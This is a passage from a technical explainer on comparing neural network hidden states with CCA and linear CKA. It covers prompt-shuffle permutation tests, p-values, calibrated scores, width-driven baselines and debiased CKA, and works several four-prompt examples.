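It is reasonable to object to a measure that depends on such things, because if the next step in a network multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix, that matrix can undo any invertible linear map, including a stretch, and leave the network's output unchanged. This was the argument for earlier measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA looks for a weighted sum of A's columns and a weighted sum of B's columns that correlate as strongly as possible, then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score summarises all the correlations. Stretching a column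 doesn't change the score, because the weights can adjust.

### Why ignoring every linear map fails

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure unchanged by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between models once their width reaches the number of prompts, n. Let X and X′ be the activation matrices of two models with the same width d ≥ n, and suppose each matrix has n linearly independent rows. We can add d − n rows to each matrix so that its rows form a basis of the d-dimensional space. Some invertible matrix M maps the first basis to the second, so XM = X′.

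Now let s be a measure that ignores invertible maps. For any third model Y,

s(X, Y) = s(XM, Y) = s(X′, Y).

The measure therefore gives the same score to X and X′, whatever the two models have learned. Every score from shuffled prompts would also equal the observed score, because the rows of X remain independent when reordered.

Centring makes the condition slightly easier to meet. Subtracting the column means makes the n rows add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions and a width of n − 1 is enough. Model B in the example has four prompts and three independent columns. Any centred column of four numbers is a weighted sum of those three, so every canonical correlation between B and any other model is 1.

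This is the usual situation for language models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a width of 4,096, while comparisons usually use one or two thousand prompts. CCA could work if we collected far more prompts than dimensions. It could also work if we first discarded most of the dimensions, but the result would then depend on how many we kept.

A measure that ignores only rotations avoids the problem, because a rotation preserves the distances between prompts and can't turn one model's geometry into another's. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the amount of variance along a direction is informative. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its input varies most, and networks trained from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. A measure that ignores variance can't distinguish two networks that agree in their high-variance directions from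 two that agree only in their low-variance ones.

### How much each direction counts

Another way to write linear CKA shows how it uses scale. The principal components of a model's centred states are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the prompts vary along them. Let λᵢ be the variance along A's i-th component, up to a constant factor, and let uᵢ be the list of the prompts' positions along it, rescaled to length 1. For B, call them μⱼ and vⱼ. In the language of matrices, the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K and the uᵢ its eigenvectors. Then

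CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² measures how similar the patterns of A's i-th component and B's j-th component are across the prompts. It is 1 if the patterns are identical or exact opposites, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Linear CKA weights each pair of components in proportion to the product of their variances. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) similarly describes linear CKA as a comparison of all pairs of components, weighted by their shares of the variance.

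In the four-prompt example, A's variances are 16 and 4, and B's are 16, 2 and 2. The first components match perfectly and contribute 16 × 16 = 256. A's second component has a squared match of ½ with each of B's two small ones, so each pair contributes 4 × 2 × ½ = 4. The topic direction contributes 97% of the total of 264 but accounts for only 80% of each model's variance. Without the other two terms, the score would still be 0.955.

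Multiplying the variances favours high-variance components more strongly than it may seem, because two models that share a component usually both have a large variance along it. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) tests this by comparing a dataset with a copy in which one component is altered. The effect on CKA grows with the square of the component's variance, while the effect on normalised Bures similarity, a related measure, grows in proportion to the variance.

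We can see why from the formula. If the copy has a completely new pattern in place of component k, uncorrelated with all the others and with the same variance, the numerator loses λₖ² and the denominator stays the same. The score is then 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ². Suppose one component has half the variance and 50 others have 1% each:

| Components replaced | Share of variance replaced | CKA with the original |
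|---|---|---|
| One small component | 1% | 0.9996 |
| All 50 small components | 50% | 0.98 |
| The large component | 50% | 0.02 |

*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a similar contrast in synthetic data. Removing the leading component reduced linear CKA from 1.0 to 0.27, but adding a little noise to the small components, those outside the directions that explain 90% of the variance, left it above 0.999. The formula implies that the leading component supplied about 93% of the sum of squared variances before it was removed.

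This weighting is desirable if the large directions are the important ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained image classifiers agreed mainly in their largest components. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. This suggests the large directions carried what the networks had learned about the task.

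However, Csiszárik and colleagues found that some low-variance directions mattered more to a network than their variance would suggest. They joined two image classifiers through a map restricted to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. A map trained to preserve the second network's output worked better than one fitted to reproduce as much of the activations' variance as possible. Linear CKA gives low-variance directions very little weight.

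### The 2019 layer-matching test

In their layer-matching test, Kornblith and colleagues trained a small image classifier ten times from different random starting weights. For each layer of one trained network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. They excluded the output layer, leaving nine candidates, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

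They ran the same test on ten Transformer encoders (the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence), each with 12 sublayers. The Transformer figures below are for activations taken after each sublayer's residual connection, where the sublayer's output is added to its input. Of the four places they tried, this is the closest to the hidden states people compare in language models today.

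| Measure | Image classifiers: correct matches (%) | Transformer encoders: correct matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
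| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 99.1 | 98.1 |

SVCCA discards the smallest principal components before it applies CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations. Linear regression measures how much of one layer's variance the other can predict. The Gaussian kernel's bandwidth is 0.4 times the median distance between examples.

On the image classifiers, linear CKA was almost always right, while the CCA measures were at best slightly better than guessing. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the division by the norms, was right only 22.2% of the time. The division is therefore essential, probably because layers with large activations would otherwise look similar to every other layer.

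The Transformer results are cited less often and are much less favourable to linear CKA. Its accuracy ranged from 73.6% to 95.6% over the four places, and both versions of CCA did better than linear CKA after the residual connection. The comparison used 75,804 tokens as rows, probably far more than the width of the models, so the problem that makes CCA useless with a few thousand prompts didn't arise. The case for using linear CKA on language models therefore rests more on how it behaves with few prompts than on it being generally better at matching layers.

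A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), supports the same conclusion. It tests whether similarity falls as two layers of the same model get further apart, using the text encoders BERT and ALBERT and the small generative model SmolLM2. With one token's state per text, linear CKA put the layers in the expected order in 93% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. With the average over all tokens, it did so in 99% to 100%. But other measures also did well with one token per text. PWCCA reached 95% to 100%, and a measure based on the best rotation between the two sets of states reached 95% to 98%.

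## The prompt-shuffle null: procedure, p-value and assumptions

The four cooking and legal prompts gave a linear CKA of 0.985. To tell whether that is high, we can compare it with the prompt-shuffle null, the scores we get from the same hidden states after shuffling the order of one model's prompts.

### What a shuffle changes

We shuffle the prompts by reordering the rows of the finished activation matrix Y. The egg prompt's row in X might then be paired with the hidden state that model B computed for the landlord prompt. The text of each prompt stays the same, and neither model runs again.

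Reordering X and Y in the same way would leave ⟨K, L⟩ unchanged, because each prompt would still be paired with itself and the sum would contain the same products in a different order. We therefore shuffle the prompts for only one model, and it makes no difference which.

A shuffle preserves each model's geometry. Model B's prompts still form two close pairs that are far apart, with the same variance along each principal component, the same width and the same outlier dimensions. The shuffle changes only how B's prompts are matched to A's. *A General Framework for Association Analysis of Heterogeneous Data* (2017) describes the same procedure for any two data tables, which removes the association between the tables and preserves the structure within each.

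The shuffle tests relational similarity, meaning whether prompts that are similar in A also tend to be similar in B. Anything that raises the score regardless of the pairing, such as a large width, also raises the shuffled scores, so an observed score well above them must come from the pairing.

### The procedure

1. Compute K, L and the observed CKA.
2. Draw a random order of the n prompts, and rearrange both the rows and the columns of L into that order.
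3. Multiply K and the rearranged L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the same ‖K‖ ‖L‖ as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The p-value estimates how often a score this high would occur if the pairing carried no information. The added 1s count the original order as one of the possible orders.

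The denominator in step 3 stays the same because rearranging a table doesn't change the sum of its squared entries, so shuffling takes little computation. With 2,000 prompts, each shuffle takes 4 million multiplications, so 999 shuffles take about 4 billion, compared with the 25 billion needed to form the two Gram matrices in the earlier example. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on a single graphics card.

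The same permutation has to apply to both the rows and columns of L. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) warns that shuffling the entries of L individually is a different test with far more possible outcomes. Four prompts have 24 orders, but there are 720 ways to rearrange the six similarities between them. In the example, four-fifths of these rearrangements would give a matrix whose rows don't sum to zero, so it couldn't be the centred Gram matrix of any model.

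### All 24 orders of the four prompts

With four prompts, we can try all 24 orders instead of drawing orders at random. L depends only on which prompts form B's two close pairs, so the 24 orders produce three different tables.

| Prompts of A that sit opposite B's two close pairs | Orders | ⟨K, L⟩ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg and butter; landlord and tenant | 8 | 264 | 0.985 |
| Egg and landlord; butter and tenant | 8 | 96 | 0.358 |
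| Egg and tenant; butter and landlord | 8 | 40 | 0.149 |

The first row includes the original order. The mean over all 24 orders is 0.498. This is the shuffle baseline, the average score for these two sets of hidden states when prompts are paired at random.

Eight of the 24 orders score at least as high as the original, so the exact p-value is 8/24, or 1/3. We don't add 1 here because the 24 orders already include the original. A near-perfect score on four prompts is therefore no evidence of shared structure. Comparing model B with itself gives a score of exactly 1, but the p-value would still be 1/3 because eight orders leave its table unchanged.

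Some researchers calculate the p-value from only the mean and standard deviation of the null. *Multi-Scale Factor Analysis of High-Dimensional Brain Signals* (2017), which uses the RV coefficient to measure connections between brain regions, subtracts the null mean from the observed score, divides by the null standard deviation and compares the resulting z-score with a normal distribution. In the four-prompt example, the observed score is 1.37 standard deviations above the mean, so a normal distribution would give a one-sided p-value of 0.085, but the correct value is 1/3. Gröger and colleagues also found that such z-scores can mislead when the null is skewed, which happens with CKA when the hidden-state width is large relative to the number of prompts. Counting shuffles avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that the null is normal.

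### How many shuffles to run

Trying every order of the prompts soon becomes impractical. Fifteen prompts have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence* describes the exact calculation as computationally demanding for larger samples. With more than fifteen prompts, we draw orders at random.

The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the observed score, p is 1/1,000, and even more similar models could not get a lower value. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), first published by Phipson and Smyth in 2010, criticises the common practice of leaving out the added 1s. *A General Framework for Association Analysis of Heterogeneous Data* does this, defining p as the share of shuffles that reach the observed score. That share can be zero, but a true permutation p-value cannot,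 because the original order is one of the possible orders and always reaches the observed score. Phipson and Smyth found that most published permutation p-values are too small by about one divided by the number of shuffles.

The formula with the added 1s is exact under conditions that *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out. Roughly, no two draws may be equivalent to each other or to the original order. In the four-prompt example, this means drawing one order from each of the two lower rows of the table. Neither reaches 0.985, so p is (1 + 0)/(1 + 2), which is again 1/3. With a thousand distinct prompts, draws almost never repeat. If they do, the formula is still valid, and Gröger and colleagues prove that ties can only make it more conservative.

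Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, based on how quickly their results settled across 50 random seeds. That is enough for a single comparison unless the result is borderline. When the true p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 199 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.015, so it could easily be 0.03 or 0.07. With 9,999 shuffles, the standard error falls to 0.002.

### The calibrated score

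The p-value does not measure how far the score is above chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore also compute a calibrated score:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

Here s is the observed CKA, and τ is a high score for random pairings. To find τ at the usual 5% level, we sort the shuffled scores and the observed one from lowest to highest, and take the score at position 0.95 × (number of shuffles + 1), rounded up. With 199 shuffles, this is the 190th of 200 scores. If τ is 0.30, an observed CKA of 0.65 becomes 0.5, 1 stays 1, and anything up to 0.30 becomes 0.

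For the four prompts, the position is 0.95 × 24, rounded up to 23. The 23rd of the 24 scores is 0.985, the same as the observed score, so the calibrated score is 0. Using the shuffle baseline of 0.498 in place of τ would have given 0.97, because the mean does not reflect how widely the shuffled scores vary. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, that version also brought unrelated data down to an appropriate baseline. The choice probably matters most with few prompts, when the shuffled scores are far apart.

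The calibrated score depends on the chosen level, so papers should state the level they used. A stricter level raises τ and lowers the calibrated score. If the level is too strict for the number of shuffles, such as 0.1% with 199 shuffles, τ is the highest score in the list and the calibrated score is always 0. A calibrated score of 0 means only that the observed score did not exceed τ, so it does not prove that the models differ.

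### Paraphrases, templates and exchangeability

The p-value is valid only if the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that if the two models share nothing, the observed pairing of prompts is as likely as any other. Under this assumption, unrelated models get a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, regardless of their widths or the number of prompts.

A list of prompts put together by a researcher does not guarantee exchangeability, but some experimental designs do. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) tests whether changing a prompt alters a model's output. It draws the same number of independent outputs from the original and changed prompts, then shuffles the prompt labels. If the change has no effect, all the outputs come from one distribution and every labelling is equally likely.

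Paraphrases are a common way to break the assumption. Suppose we write each of the four prompts in five ways, and each model gives all five versions of a prompt the same hidden state. CKA on the resulting 20 rows is still 0.985, because each entry of K and L appears 25 times. But the shuffle baseline falls from 0.498 to 0.079, and fewer than one in a billion random orders of the 20 rows would reach the observed score. With 999 shuffles, p would almost certainly be 0.001.

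Adding paraphrases makes worthless evidence appear overwhelming, but we have learnt only that both models treat paraphrases alike, and nothing more about how they relate cooking to law. Repeated templates cause the same problem. Fifty prompts of the form "How long should I boil …?" may have similar hidden states in any model, and an ordinary shuffle breaks up that cluster.

To fix this, we can keep the five versions of each prompt together and reorder only the four groups. We then get the same three scores as before, and p returns to 1/3. This is easiest when all groups are the same size. Otherwise, we can swap only groups of equal size, or keep one prompt from each group and use the ordinary shuffle. Likewise, in matrices with one row per token, all the tokens of a prompt have to move together.

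The number of groups then limits how small the p-value can be. Six groups have 720 orders, so p can't fall below 1/720 even if the groups contain thousands of prompts.

Gröger and colleagues mention a second kind of restricted shuffle, which reorders prompts only within their group. It tests whether the models represent the differences between prompts in the same group similarly. This is useful when we suspect that broad topics produce the score.

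Restricting a shuffle can change the conclusion. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether several metrics are associated with transfer scores across 21 language models, so it shuffled models rather than prompts. For the metric ANC, shuffling the transfer scores freely gave a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling them only within model families gave 0.405. The association may therefore come mostly from differences between families. However, small families allow few orderings, which makes a real association within families hard to detect. Another metric, ILO, still passed the restricted test, with a p-value of 0.014.

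### Testing many model pairs

Ten models form 45 pairs. Even if no pair were related, we would expect about two of the 45 tests to give a p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction, a common remedy, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. It is valid even when the tests depend on one another, which is useful here because comparisons such as Llama–Qwen and Llama–Gemma share a model.

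We also have to decide which tests to correct together. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, applies Holm's correction separately to each family of tests, such as the comparisons of all 78 pairs of models on a single metric.

Correcting for more tests requires more shuffles. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models with 500 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives at least 0.41 here, so no pair could have passed at the 0.05 level with fewer than 4,079 shuffles. They instead used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the pairs that pass. When every p-value is below 0.05, as theirs were, every pair passes this correction.

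The added 1s also matter for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth were especially worried about p-values of exactly zero in this setting, because zero multiplied by 204 is still zero and would survive any correction that multiplies p-values. Reporting only the best of many layer pairs is also multiple testing, so each shuffle has to repeat that selection.

### A tiny similarity can be significant

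A low p-value can come from a strong similarity or from a large number of prompts. Shi and colleagues give a formula that quantifies the effect of the number of prompts for debiased CKA, a version of the score whose average over shuffles is exactly zero. The standard deviation of debiased CKA over shuffles of n prompts is √(2 / (n(n − 3))), whatever the two models are. The table applies the formula to a debiased score of 0.005, which is negligible by ordinary standards.

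| Prompts | Standard deviation over shuffles | A score of 0.005 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0144 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 35 |

A score of 0.005 would look like chance with 100 prompts, but with 10,000 prompts no shuffled score would reach it in any realistic number of shuffles, even though the similarity is just as weak. It is therefore best to report the p-value as evidence that some similarity exists and the score as a measure of its size. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* also separates the two, using the observed statistic as the effect size.

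All 204 vision–language pairs were significant for both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the p-values could not separate the two measures. The measures' different trends with model size were visible only in the calibrated scores.

### LAYERSCOPE: 32 comparisons with 1,000 shuffles each

In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied the shuffle to models that retrieve videos from written queries by placing text and video in a shared space. They compared text layers with video layers inside the same model, not two model families, but the test works the same way. Row i of one matrix belongs to a text and row i of the other to its video.

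The 32 comparisons covered every combination of four models, two retrieval datasets and four relative depths fixed in advance. Each used 1,000 reassignments of the texts to the videos, which left both sets of hidden states unchanged. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/1,001.

| Measure | Comparisons in which the true pairing beat all 1,000 shuffles |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 32 of 32 |
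| Neighbour overlap | 32 of 32 |
| Cosine similarity of matched pairs minus that of unmatched pairs | 32 of 32 |
| Error of a rotation fitted on some pairs and tested on others | 31 of 32 |
| Retrieval quality | 26 of 32 |

The CKA results remain significant at the 0.05 level after correction for 32 tests, since the corrected p-value is 32/1,001, or 0.032. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible corrected p-value would have been 32/501, or 0.064, so no result could have been significant.

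Retrieval quality had a p-value of 0.05 or less in 27 of the 32 comparisons. In the other five, linear CKA had the smallest p-value the test allowed, but retrieval was not clearly better with the true pairing than with a random one. These five were mostly at the earlier depths of two of the models. I think this is the most useful result for anyone reading CKA p-values, because it shows that two sets of hidden states can share a clearly detectable geometry that is still too weak, or of the wrong kind, to match individual items.

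Every CKA comparison had the same p-value, so Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also measured how many standard deviations the observed score was above the shuffled mean. This distance differs between comparisons, but it also grows with the number of prompts, so it is not a pure measure of strength either.

They also computed sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the overall distribution of the text states with that of the video states. The shuffle cannot test this measure because it ignores which text belongs to which video, so shuffling does not change it. A smaller distance usually went with better retrieval, but the pair of layers with the smallest distance was never the best pair for retrieval. On average, its retrieval score was 0.30 lower than the best pair's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

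### Shuffling and bootstrapping

A bootstrap can estimate how much the observed score would change with a different sample of prompts, which a shuffle does not show. It resamples the prompts with replacement, as Fang and colleagues did, and keeps each prompt's row in X paired with its row in Y. The range containing the middle 95% of the resampled scores is a rough confidence interval for CKA.

The bootstrap can't replace the shuffle because it preserves the pairing of hidden states by prompt. A bootstrap interval that excludes zero doesn't show that two models are related, since CKA is never negative and unrelated models also score above zero.

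The four prompts have 256 equally likely bootstrap resamples. Four of these repeat a single prompt and have no defined score, and the other 252 score between 0.985 and 1. In 84 of those 252, only two different prompts appear, and the score is exactly 1 because any two points lie on a line. Someone who ran only the bootstrap would conclude that the similarity was nearly perfect and almost certain, although the shuffle gives a p-value of 1/3.

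Larger prompt sets have a milder form of this problem. A bootstrap resample of 1,000 prompts contains only about 632 different ones on average. Having fewer different prompts raises the score expected by chance, so bootstrap scores can be too high.

The bootstrap is better than the shuffle for comparing two scores. To find out whether Llama resembles Qwen more than it resembles Gemma, we can compute both scores on each resampled set of prompts and look at the difference. We can't use the shuffle for this, because both scores may be far above their nulls.

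*PerfArena* shuffles which model wrote which solution to test whether the models differ at all, then uses a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples to test which pairs of models differ. The bootstrap draws whole programming problems, because results for the same problem in different programming languages are correlated. One of the two competitions has only 10 problems, which left those tests with little power. In a CKA comparison, the bootstrap should likewise draw whole groups of paraphrases rather than single prompts.

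## Why unrelated activations can score high: prompt count, width and layer search

Shuffling the four prompts removes any relation between the two models, but the average CKA was still 0.498 out of a maximum of 1. We can calculate this baseline exactly from the number of prompts and one number per model. The calculation also shows why wide models and short prompt lists produce high scores.

### A formula for the shuffle baseline

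A shuffle rearranges the entries of L but keeps diagonal entries on the diagonal, so we can average the diagonal and off-diagonal entries separately.

- **On the diagonal.** The diagonal entries of K add up to its trace, tr K. Over all shuffles, each of them is multiplied on average by the mean diagonal entry of L, which is tr L / n. This group contributes tr K × tr L / n to the average of ⟨K, L⟩.
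- **Off the diagonal.** Every row of a centred Gram matrix sums to zero, so the off-diagonal entries add up to −tr K in K and −tr L in L. There are n(n − 1) of them in each table. Their average contribution is tr K × tr L / (n(n − 1)), which is positive because the two minus signs cancel.

The two contributions add up to tr K × tr L / (n − 1). Dividing by ‖K‖ ‖L‖, which a shuffle doesn't change, gives

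shuffle baseline = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1).

PR_A is model A's participation ratio, (tr K)² / ‖K‖², and PR_B is the same quantity for model B. Shi and colleagues prove this formula for CKA and point out that statisticians already knew it for the RV coefficient.

The participation ratio is an effective number of dimensions. If ten principal components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one component has half the variance and 50 others have 1% each, it is only 3.9, even though the states vary along 51 directions.

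In the four-prompt example, A's components have variances of 16 and 4, so PR_A is 20² / 272, or 1.47. B's have variances of 16, 2 and 2, so PR_B is 20² / 264, or 1.52. The square root of their product is 1.49, and dividing by 3 gives 0.498, the same as the average over all 24 prompt orders.

The formula is exact for any two sets of hidden states, so we can find the baseline without shuffling. We still need shuffles for the p-value, which depends on how widely the shuffled scores vary around the baseline.

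### Wide models and few prompts

A participation ratio can't exceed the model's width or n − 1, where n is the number of prompts. If both models reach n − 1, the baseline is 1 and every shuffle scores as a perfect match.

Random numbers come close to this limit. Suppose every entry of X and Y is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the states have no preferred direction. With a width of 4,096, each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is about 4,096, while the off-diagonal entries are typically about ±64. For 200 prompts, the squared diagonal entries add up to about 3.4 billion and the squared off-diagonal entries to only 0.16 billion. Both Gram matrices are therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which stays the same when the prompts are shuffled.

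In general, the diagonal's share of ‖K‖² for such data is about d/(d + n), where d is the width. This is also the shuffle baseline for two models of equal width. The table gives calculated rather than measured values for a width of 4,096.

| Prompts | Calculated baseline for directionless random states |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 |

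For unequal widths, we take the square root of the product of the two fractions. With 2,000 prompts and widths of 2,048 and 4,096, that gives 0.58.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested this with simulated data in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with unrelated random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as the second matrix became wider. The approximation above gives a rise from roughly 0.07 to 0.71. The score can't rise further while the first matrix has 1,024 columns, and both matrices would have to be wider for it to approach 1.

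### Effective dimensions matter more than width

Width is a poor guide to the baseline of a real model. A few components usually account for much of the variance in hidden states, so the participation ratio can be far below the width. If that ratio is 20 in both models, the baseline for 200 prompts is 20/199, or 0.10, whether the models are 2,048 or 8,192 wide. The same calculation gave 0.95 for states of width 4,096 with equal variance in every direction.

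Outlier dimensions lower the baseline. If one direction accounts for 90% of a model's variance, its participation ratio is at most 1.23, and two such models would have a baseline of about 0.001 with 1,000 prompts. Clipping or removing the outliers spreads the variance over more directions and raises the baseline. Scores computed with different preprocessing therefore have different baselines, even when the models and prompts are the same.

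The participation ratio in the formula is measured on the chosen prompts, and it tends to grow toward a limit, γ, as we add more of them. If the states are roughly normally distributed, the baseline for two similar models is about γ/(γ + n), which is the earlier fraction with γ in place of the width. Keeping the baseline below 0.05 therefore takes about 19 prompts per effective dimension, or about 1,900 prompts if γ is 100.

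### Shuffled brain data that scored almost as high

Murphy and colleagues also used ordinary CKA to compare the layers of two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. For functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels, correctly paired data from 720 images scored only slightly higher than shuffled data. For magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, the two scores were equal.

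Without the shuffle, the high scores would have suggested that both networks process images much as the brain does. Debiased CKA, explained below, was near zero for the shuffled data and showed a small positive similarity for functional MRI. It also reproduced the known pattern from earlier work in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

Comparing brain regions of different sizes makes the problem worse. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average, and one face-selective region had 112. If the voxels were independent random numbers, the larger region's baseline score against the same network layer would be about twice the smaller one's. Similarly, when someone compares a Llama model with a narrow and a wide Qwen model, the wide model can appear more similar just because it is wider.

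Shuffled brain responses scored differently from random numbers, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA may be sensitive to a general pattern shared by all such recordings. The baseline formula gives a simpler explanation. Many voxels respond alike, so brain data has a lower participation ratio than independent random columns. Data from any source would have the same average score after shuffling if it had the same participation ratio and number of images.

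### Width inflates genuine similarity too

A high baseline also distorts the scores of related models. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which each model's hidden state mixes a shared random signal with its own noise. If the signal makes up a share ρ of the variance in both models, CKA approaches ρ² as the number of prompts grows. But if the number of prompts stays fixed while the models get wider, CKA approaches 1, however small the shared signal is.

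For intermediate sizes, the expected score in this case is about (d + nρ²)/(d + n). Suppose the signal is half the variance, so the true similarity is 0.25, and we use 1,000 prompts. The score is then 0.63 at a width of 1,024, 0.85 at 4,096 and 0.92 at 8,192. A researcher who plotted these scores against model size would see a clear rise, even though the true similarity stayed the same.

Gröger and colleagues also tested for the effect in two families of trained vision models. Within each family, the models differ in width but share their training data and objective. They compared models within each family on the same 1,024 images, and the calibration threshold τ rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88. Wider trained networks therefore need a larger correction, although participation ratio may be the more direct cause.

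### Debiased CKA

Most of the inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each prompt is compared with itself. These entries are never negative and reveal nothing about how one prompt relates to another. Debiased CKA leaves them out:

1. Set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero.
2. Recentre the remaining entries. From each one, subtract its row's sum divided by n − 2 and its column's sum divided by n − 2, then add the sum of the whole table divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Leave the diagonal at zero.
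3. Take the cosine between the two resulting tables.

Step 2 divides by n − 2 instead of n so that every row sums to zero again without its diagonal entry. The recentring gives the same result whether we start from the centred or the uncentred Gram matrix. The method needs at least four prompts.

For the four prompts, every row of K and L sums to −5 once the diagonal is gone. Recentring therefore adds 5/3 to every off-diagonal entry. Multiplying the results by 3 makes them whole numbers and doesn't affect the cosine. The entries for the egg prompt are then:

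| Egg prompt compared with | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Butter | 14 | 14 |
| Landlord | −4 | −7 |
| Tenant | −10 | −7 |

The other three rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so one row is enough to compute the score. The products add up to 14 × 14 + 4 × 7 + 10 × 7 = 294. The squares add up to 312 for A and 294 for B, so the score is 294 / √(312 × 294) = 0.971.

| Prompts of A that sit opposite B's two close pairs | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
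|---|---|---|
| Egg and butter; landlord and tenant | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Egg and landlord; butter and tenant | 0.358 | −0.277 |
| Egg and tenant; butter and landlord | 0.149 | −0.693 |

The three debiased scores average zero, and by the same argument as before, they always will. In each table, the diagonal is zero and the other entries add up to zero, so when one table is shuffled at random, each entry of the other is multiplied by zero on average.

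Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and slightly negative values are normal for unrelated models. They don't mean the models have opposite geometries.

### Why the second step is needed

Dropping the diagonal without recentring gives an older measure called the modified RV coefficient. It stayed close to zero in Murphy and colleagues' simulation, as debiased CKA did. But the off-diagonal entries of a centred Gram matrix have a slightly negative average, so two unrelated matrices still agree slightly if we only remove the diagonal.

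The remainder is negligible with 1,024 rows but can matter with fewer. For 200 prompts and states of width 4,096 with no preferred direction, the modified coefficient has a calculated baseline of about 0.09. In the four-prompt example, it averages 0.20 over the shuffles.

### What debiasing leaves to the shuffle

Debiasing moves the mean of the null to zero, but its variance is still 2/(n(n − 3)). Counting the free entries shows why. A symmetric n × n table with a zero diagonal has n(n − 1)/2 separate entries, and requiring each row to sum to zero leaves n(n − 3)/2 of them free. The variance is one divided by this number, which is also the average squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in a space with that many dimensions.

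With four prompts, the standard deviation is 0.71. The debiased score of 0.971 is therefore 1.37 standard deviations above the mean, no further than the ordinary score was, and p is still 1/3.

With many prompts, debiasing and calibration give nearly the same score. If all the centred states in each model have about the same length and both models have the same baseline b, debiased CKA equals (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the ordinary score. The calibrated score has the same form, with the threshold τ in place of b. With a thousand prompts, the shuffled scores vary so little that τ is usually only slightly above b. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the calibrated score likewise closely matched debiased CKA. Shuffling is more general, because it also works for similarity measures that have no debiased version.

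### When only some dimensions are recorded

Debiased CKA can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied what happens when the columns are a small sample of a larger set, as they are when electrodes pick up a few of the neurons in a brain region. The average debiased score is then about the true CKA divided by

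√((1 + (γ_A − 1)/q_A) × (1 + (γ_B − 1)/q_B)),

where γ_A and γ_B are the participation ratios of the full representations and q_A and q_B are the numbers of columns recorded. The approximation assumes that every column has the same variance.

In one simulation, the two representations match perfectly and have 300 dimensions, but only 200 columns of each are observed. The formula gives an expected score of 0.40 instead of the correct score of 1. More prompts would not help, because the missing information is in the unobserved columns.

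The cause is similar to that of the diagonal problem. Each entry of a Gram matrix is a sum over columns, so the denominator of CKA, which multiplies a Gram matrix by itself, includes terms that multiply a column by itself. These terms make the denominator too large when there are few columns. Chun and colleagues remove them. When they compared two separate sets of electrodes from the same region of the same monkey, their estimator gave a score close to 1, while the ordinary and debiased scores were both well below 1.

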